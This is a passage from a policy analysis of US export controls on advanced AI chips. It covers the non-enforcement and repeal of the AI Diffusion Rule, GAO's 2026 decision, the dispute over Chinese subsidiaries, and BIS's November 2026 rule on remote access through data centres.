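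Chinese companies made heavy use of the opening. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, summarises Wall Street Journal reporting on data centres in Malaysia. ByteDance, which created TikTok, was the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware owned by the provider Aolani Cloud. Alibaba planned to use Nvidia servers at another site. Nvidia had asked its cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers below a share that varied between 30% and 49%. Such high limits suggest that Nvidia saw renting to Chinese companies as normal business that needed some restraint.

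Critics thought this defeated the purpose of the chip controls, since a Chinese laboratory could train its best models on American chips without importing any. A former Biden security official cited by Parekh argued that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule mattered more than any sale of chips to China. The official pointed out that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were importing about $80 billion of AI chips in 2026. That figure does not show how many of the chips served Chinese customers, but the rule would have capped the number available to rent in Malaysia, and the May guidance set no cap.

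Parekh defends the arrangement, arguing that two administrations chose to leave remote access open and that in return American chips and software became the foundation for AI abroad. A rented chip also stays outside China, so the United States can put pressure on its owner. These are reasonable arguments for allowing some rental, but they do not explain why the law should allow unlimited rental while BIS restricts sales of the same chips to the same companies.

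### The data-centre control of 19 November 2026

BIS eventually accepted the critics' point. In announcing the new rule, BIS (2026) said it wanted to align protections on remote access more closely with its controls on physical shipments. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and added § 744.24 to the EAR. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced computing chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

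Significant means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS had used for the limits in the AI Diffusion Rule. The EAR define it for a single chip as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on, and a chip that handles several sizes is assigned its highest result. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. This is consistent with a separate rule in which BIS gives the H200 as an example of a chip below 21,000. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. A total TPP of 12,000,000 is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about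 330 of Nvidia's later B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

This threshold is low, at less than half of the 1,700 chips a year that a middle-tier buyer could have ordered under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. The servers would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the level at which BIS had advised closer checks in 2025. On the same assumptions as before, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so BIS is controlling far more than the training of the largest models. The threshold depends on how much computing power Chinese companies can use, so a huge data centre that rents them only a few hundred chips stays below it.

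In the Malaysian example, the retailer's 2,000 H100s total about 31.6 million units, and the server maker now needs a licence whatever the retailer plans to do with its model. If the retailer rented 700 chips, or about 11 million units, § 744.24 would not apply. The server maker would still need a licence because the November rule also requires one for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

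The main change from 2025 is that a company now has to know who its customer's ultimate parent is and how many chips the customer can use. The old test depended on the future use of a model, which the seller could rarely predict and BIS could rarely prove. A data centre's contracts and records should show how many chips a customer can use, though the customer can still hide its ownership. The new control covers running models as well as training them, and exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users. That exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, and BIS may find it hard to police, because a company can quickly switch the same chips from running a recommender system to training a language model.

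BIS still regulates the chips rather than the rental itself, but it has extended the control to later changes of use. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and then rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even if the person who holds the chips had no part in the original sale. BIS will decide applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so the control could be strict or lenient.

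Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule appeared must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", which matters most to operators that need to keep buying American chips. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes "contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users. An operator that had relied on the 2009 opinion would have good reason to contest them.

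Some ways around the control remain. BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as a single system. A Chinese company could avoid this by renting 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but it would work well enough for running a finished model for many users. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) points out that Chinese companies can also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Export controls do not easily cover the chips in those data centres because the chips never leave the country.

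The first effects were nonetheless large. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues collected by early December, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries that the rule names. The new licence requirement for those countries could alone explain this, but data centre operators with Chinese tenants were also reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold, which suggests that § 744.24 also had an effect. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step" against loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

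## From non-enforcement to formal repeal, May 2025 to November 2026

The announcement of 13 May 2025 combined three legally distinct acts. An agency can decline to enforce a rule, which removes the threat of penalties but leaves the rule in force. Rescinding the rule takes a new regulation published in the Federal Register, and replacing it takes a regulation with new requirements. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, listed the three separately. Only the non-enforcement happened in May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, for another 18 months.

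BIS could have formally suspended the AI Diffusion Rule while it worked on a replacement. It suspended another regulation, the Affiliates Rule, in November 2025 by publishing a final rule that paused it for a year. The Affiliates Rule had extended BIS controls to affiliates of certain listed companies. Shortly before the suspension, the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) had worried that the Affiliates Rule would, like the AI Diffusion Rule, "continue to lurk" in the EAR and confuse exporters. In January 2026 BIS amended its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, but it still did not rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* points out.

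### The GAO decision of May 2026

On 19 November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates the executive branch for Congress, whether the May announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The 1996 law requires agencies to send every new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove it through special procedures.

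GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that the planned rescission was not yet a final act, because the Commerce Department had taken none of the steps needed to repeal a regulation. The two versions of the department's press release had left this unclear, since one said that the department had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the AI Diffusion Rule would remain in the regulations until the process was complete. GAO found that the blanket non-enforcement, however, was a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect.

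Commerce argued that the announcement was not a final action. It relied on a test from the federal appeals court in Washington, under which an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide whether a private party can sue, whereas the Congressional Review Act concerns oversight by Congress. In any case, GAO thought the non-enforcement order was final, because Commerce had not asked for comments on it or issued it as a draft, and could not name any procedure in which it was a preliminary step.

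The department's better argument was that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. The Act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures if they do not substantially affect outsiders' rights or obligations. Commerce cited two GAO decisions that applied this exemption. One concerned the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting people who crossed the border illegally, and the other the end of a programme that returned some migrants to Mexico while they waited for hearings. In both cases GAO found that the agency had changed its practice without changing anyone's legal rights.

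GAO thought BIS had gone beyond setting priorities among cases by deciding to give a whole regulation no effect, which suspended licensing and reporting duties for every exporter. GAO compared this to a January 2026 case in which the credit union regulator had stopped requiring some credit unions to report their overdraft fee income. It also quoted Commerce's claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", an effect that makes the policy hard to describe as an internal matter.

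This reasoning is somewhat at odds with GAO's earlier decisions. GAO accepted that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, so exporters' obligations had not changed on paper, and it had exempted the border policies for that same reason. In January 2024 it had also exempted an Education Department policy that spared student loan borrowers most penalties for missed payments. But that policy lasted 12 months, interest continued to accrue, and the department still told borrowers who could pay to do so. BIS set no end date and told the whole industry that the rule was finished. The difference is one of degree, but it is large. On Commerce's view, an agency could set aside any regulation by press release, and Congress would have nothing to review until the agency formally repealed it.

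The decision had little practical effect. GAO cannot make an agency submit a rule or resume enforcement. Congress could have tried to pass a resolution of disapproval, but the president can veto one, and even a successful resolution would not have obliged BIS to bring a case. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. Most of the risk was that a future administration might enforce the rule. The government normally has five years to seek civil penalties, so BIS could in principle bring a case over a 2025 shipment until 2030. The company would have a good defence, since BIS had publicly said it would not enforce the rule.

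### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

The legal status of the rule mattered most where the rule had rewritten older controls. One of these was a November 2023 licence requirement, originally in § 744.23 of the EAR, for chips sold to foreign subsidiaries of companies from China, Macau and other D:5 countries. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips to § 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the rule.

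A May 2026 memo and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that this had suspended the older requirement too, because § 744.23 had not required a licence for these chips since January 2025. The only provision that did was part of a rule that BIS had told its officials not to enforce. If BIS meant what it had announced, a seller could supply a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence and expect no penalty.

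BIS rejected this on 31 May 2026. In response to questions about whether it still enforced the 2023 requirement, it said "the answer is yes". BIS reasoned that because the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, the non-enforcement policy covered § 742.6 only for buyers without a parent in China or another D:5 country. On 17 June, it added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

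BIS was right that the requirement had never lapsed as law, because declining to enforce a rule does not remove it from the regulations. It is harder to say what sellers could reasonably have expected. In BIS's favour, it had told sellers in its May 2025 diversion guidance to be suspicious of a buyer that would not say where its ultimate parent was. That advice would have made less sense if a Chinese parent no longer triggered a licence requirement. Lawyers also assumed that older controls had survived. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* told clients that those on China, Russia and certain Middle Eastern countries remained, although that advice concerned the buyer's location, not its ownership.

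One point against BIS is that it waited a year to clarify the issue and then described its policy more narrowly than before. In May 2025 it told officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but in May 2026 it described this as a decision not to enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements". GAO had read the original announcement more broadly. Nineteen days before BIS's answer, it cited the same paragraph of § 742.6 as one of the provisions that no longer worked in practice, though it was not considering Chinese subsidiaries. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) blamed the "ambiguity" on the way the government had rolled back the rule.

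Nobody has established how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought without a licence. Reuters reported that one unnamed supply-chain source put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described a possible "18-month enforcement gap", but only about 12 and a half months passed between the announcement and the guidance. It also cited a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap. Nvidia said the government had told it of the licence requirement by letter. If so, Nvidia, the largest seller of these chips, had no reason to think the requirement had ended. But the companies that build its chips into servers and resell them may not have received such a letter.

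BIS seems to have suspected that some unlicensed sales had taken place. In the guidance, it reminded exporters how to report their own violations and told "bona fide" data centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing or servicing chips. Without that assurance, an operator that learned its chips had arrived without a required licence would have had to worry about GP10, just like users of Huawei's Ascend chips, to whom BIS gave no comparable relief.

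Non-enforcement also raised a concern about chip factories such as Taiwan's TSMC. A day after the AI Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register, BIS published the foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It requires a factory to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data centre chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or the factory can overcome the presumption in another way. One way is to show that the finished chip has few enough transistors. For exports in 2027, a chip without high-bandwidth memory qualifies if it has fewer than 35 billion, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

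The presumption has little effect where no licence requirement applies. Under the worldwide requirement, a factory had to consider whether it needed a licence for a designer almost anywhere. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, a factory making chips for a Singapore designer with no known Chinese parent had less legal reason to find out whether the designer was a front for someone else.

### The draft replacement of February 2026

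BIS first outlined a replacement in the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, which lists the rules agencies plan to write. It intended to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI securely abroad. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News.

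According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), the draft would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. This was the most sweeping feature of the rule it was meant to replace, so the draft was not obviously simpler. The conditions would have depended on the size of the order. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give Washington assurances, and that installations of up to 200,000 could have required visits from US export control officials. For 200,000 chips or more, officials considered requiring foreign countries to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees (Freifeld, 2026).

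Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help stop diversion to China but that its licence requirements were "overly broad". The same objection applied to the AI Diffusion Rule, since a worldwide requirement makes every honest buyer deal with the US government.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after submitting it, and gave no reason. A US official told Freifeld that the text "was always a draft and remains a draft". The episode probably explains much of the delay in repealing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had planned to rescind the rule and issue its replacement at the same time, so a disagreement about the replacement also held up the rescission.

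### The repeal and the new country licences

BIS repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same regulation (RIN 0694-AK50) that introduced the data centre control in § 744.24. In its press release, BIS said that the National Security Council and the Treasury had directed the drafting of the AI Diffusion Rule and had written it themselves. This is an odd statement for the agency responsible for export controls to make about its own regulation, and it suggests that others had made the main decisions.

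The repeal removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The investment writer Michael Gayed lists the deletions in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). They include the worldwide licence requirement, the country tiers and their computing limits, the exceptions for close allies and small orders, and the caps on approved data centre companies. The repeal also removed the controls on model weights, the foreign direct product rule written for them, and the red flag that warned sellers about them.

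BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Morrison Foerster calls "a major development": a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which serves companies in the chip supply chain, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips. The second matters more because the new controls depend on it. If chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia fell outside the EAR, exporters could easily avoid a licence requirement for Malaysia.

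The new rule restores the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security and missile technology concerns, including Gulf states. BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers in these five countries with a US headquarters or ultimate parent do not need a licence if the seller reports the transactions. Gayed says the first monthly reporting period began on 1 December.

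The table shows how the position changed for different buyers, but omits § 744.24 and the special status that data centre companies could obtain under the AI Diffusion Rule.

| Buyer of advanced computing chips | Licence needed under the AI Diffusion Rule? | Licence needed in practice, May 2025 to November 2026? | Licence needed since 19 November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No, if it certified its use | No | No |
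| Indian company in India | Yes, above the small-order limit | No | No |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Yes, above the small-order limit | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, above the small-order limit | No | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia | Yes, above the small-order limit | No | No, if the seller reports the sale |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes | Yes, according to BIS; critics disagreed | Yes |

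The Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system.

BIS also responded to the concern about chip factories by giving them fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a customer designs chips in a country subject to a licence requirement. The rule now takes into account where the designer's ultimate parent is based. The new country licence requirements make the presumption effective again in Singapore and Malaysia, but designers in countries without a licence requirement still face less scrutiny.

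### Whether this was the simpler rule BIS had promised

Gayed thinks BIS kept its word. He calls the regulation one of the "largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy" because it ends the rationing of chips across more than 120 countries and favours American companies in five growing markets. He was recommending Nvidia's shares to investors, but his description of the repeal is fair. A buyer in Poland or India no longer has to deal with tiers, allowances or certificates, and no country has a fixed quota.

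Others saw the changes mainly as new restrictions. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) expected "significantly more scrutiny" of sales to data centres owned by third parties. Morrison Foerster warned that some of the changes were unexpected and would have major consequences for many industries. Under § 744.24, a seller must investigate a data centre's tenants as well as its owner, which is no simpler than counting chips against a quota.

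Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Gayed compares the new regulation with the January 2025 rule, which BIS never enforced. For exporters, the relevant comparison was with the previous 18 months, when they could sell to most of the world without a licence, and by that comparison their burden went up in November 2026. For a small Malaysian buyer, the new regulation is stricter than even the January 2025 rule, which had an exception for small orders.

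The regulation also undercuts one of BIS's reasons for withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 BIS objected to the "second-tier status" that the rule gave dozens of countries. It has now singled out five of them and lists "downgrading the country's status" among its possible penalties for others. The new approach is still easier to defend, because BIS ties its treatment of the five to a stated risk of diversion, whereas the middle tier grouped Poland and Switzerland with every other country that had not made the top list. But that difference may matter little to a company in Singapore that has never diverted a chip.

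BIS says in its summary that the regulation formalises the rescission, but does not call the regulation the promised replacement. The spring 2025 plan was to remove parts of the old rule and to create a framework for deploying American AI abroad. BIS has achieved the first aim. The exemption for American companies partly achieves the second, but a trusted foreign company in one of the five countries gets no equivalent. BIS issued the regulation as an interim final rule, so it is already in force but can still be revised. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.
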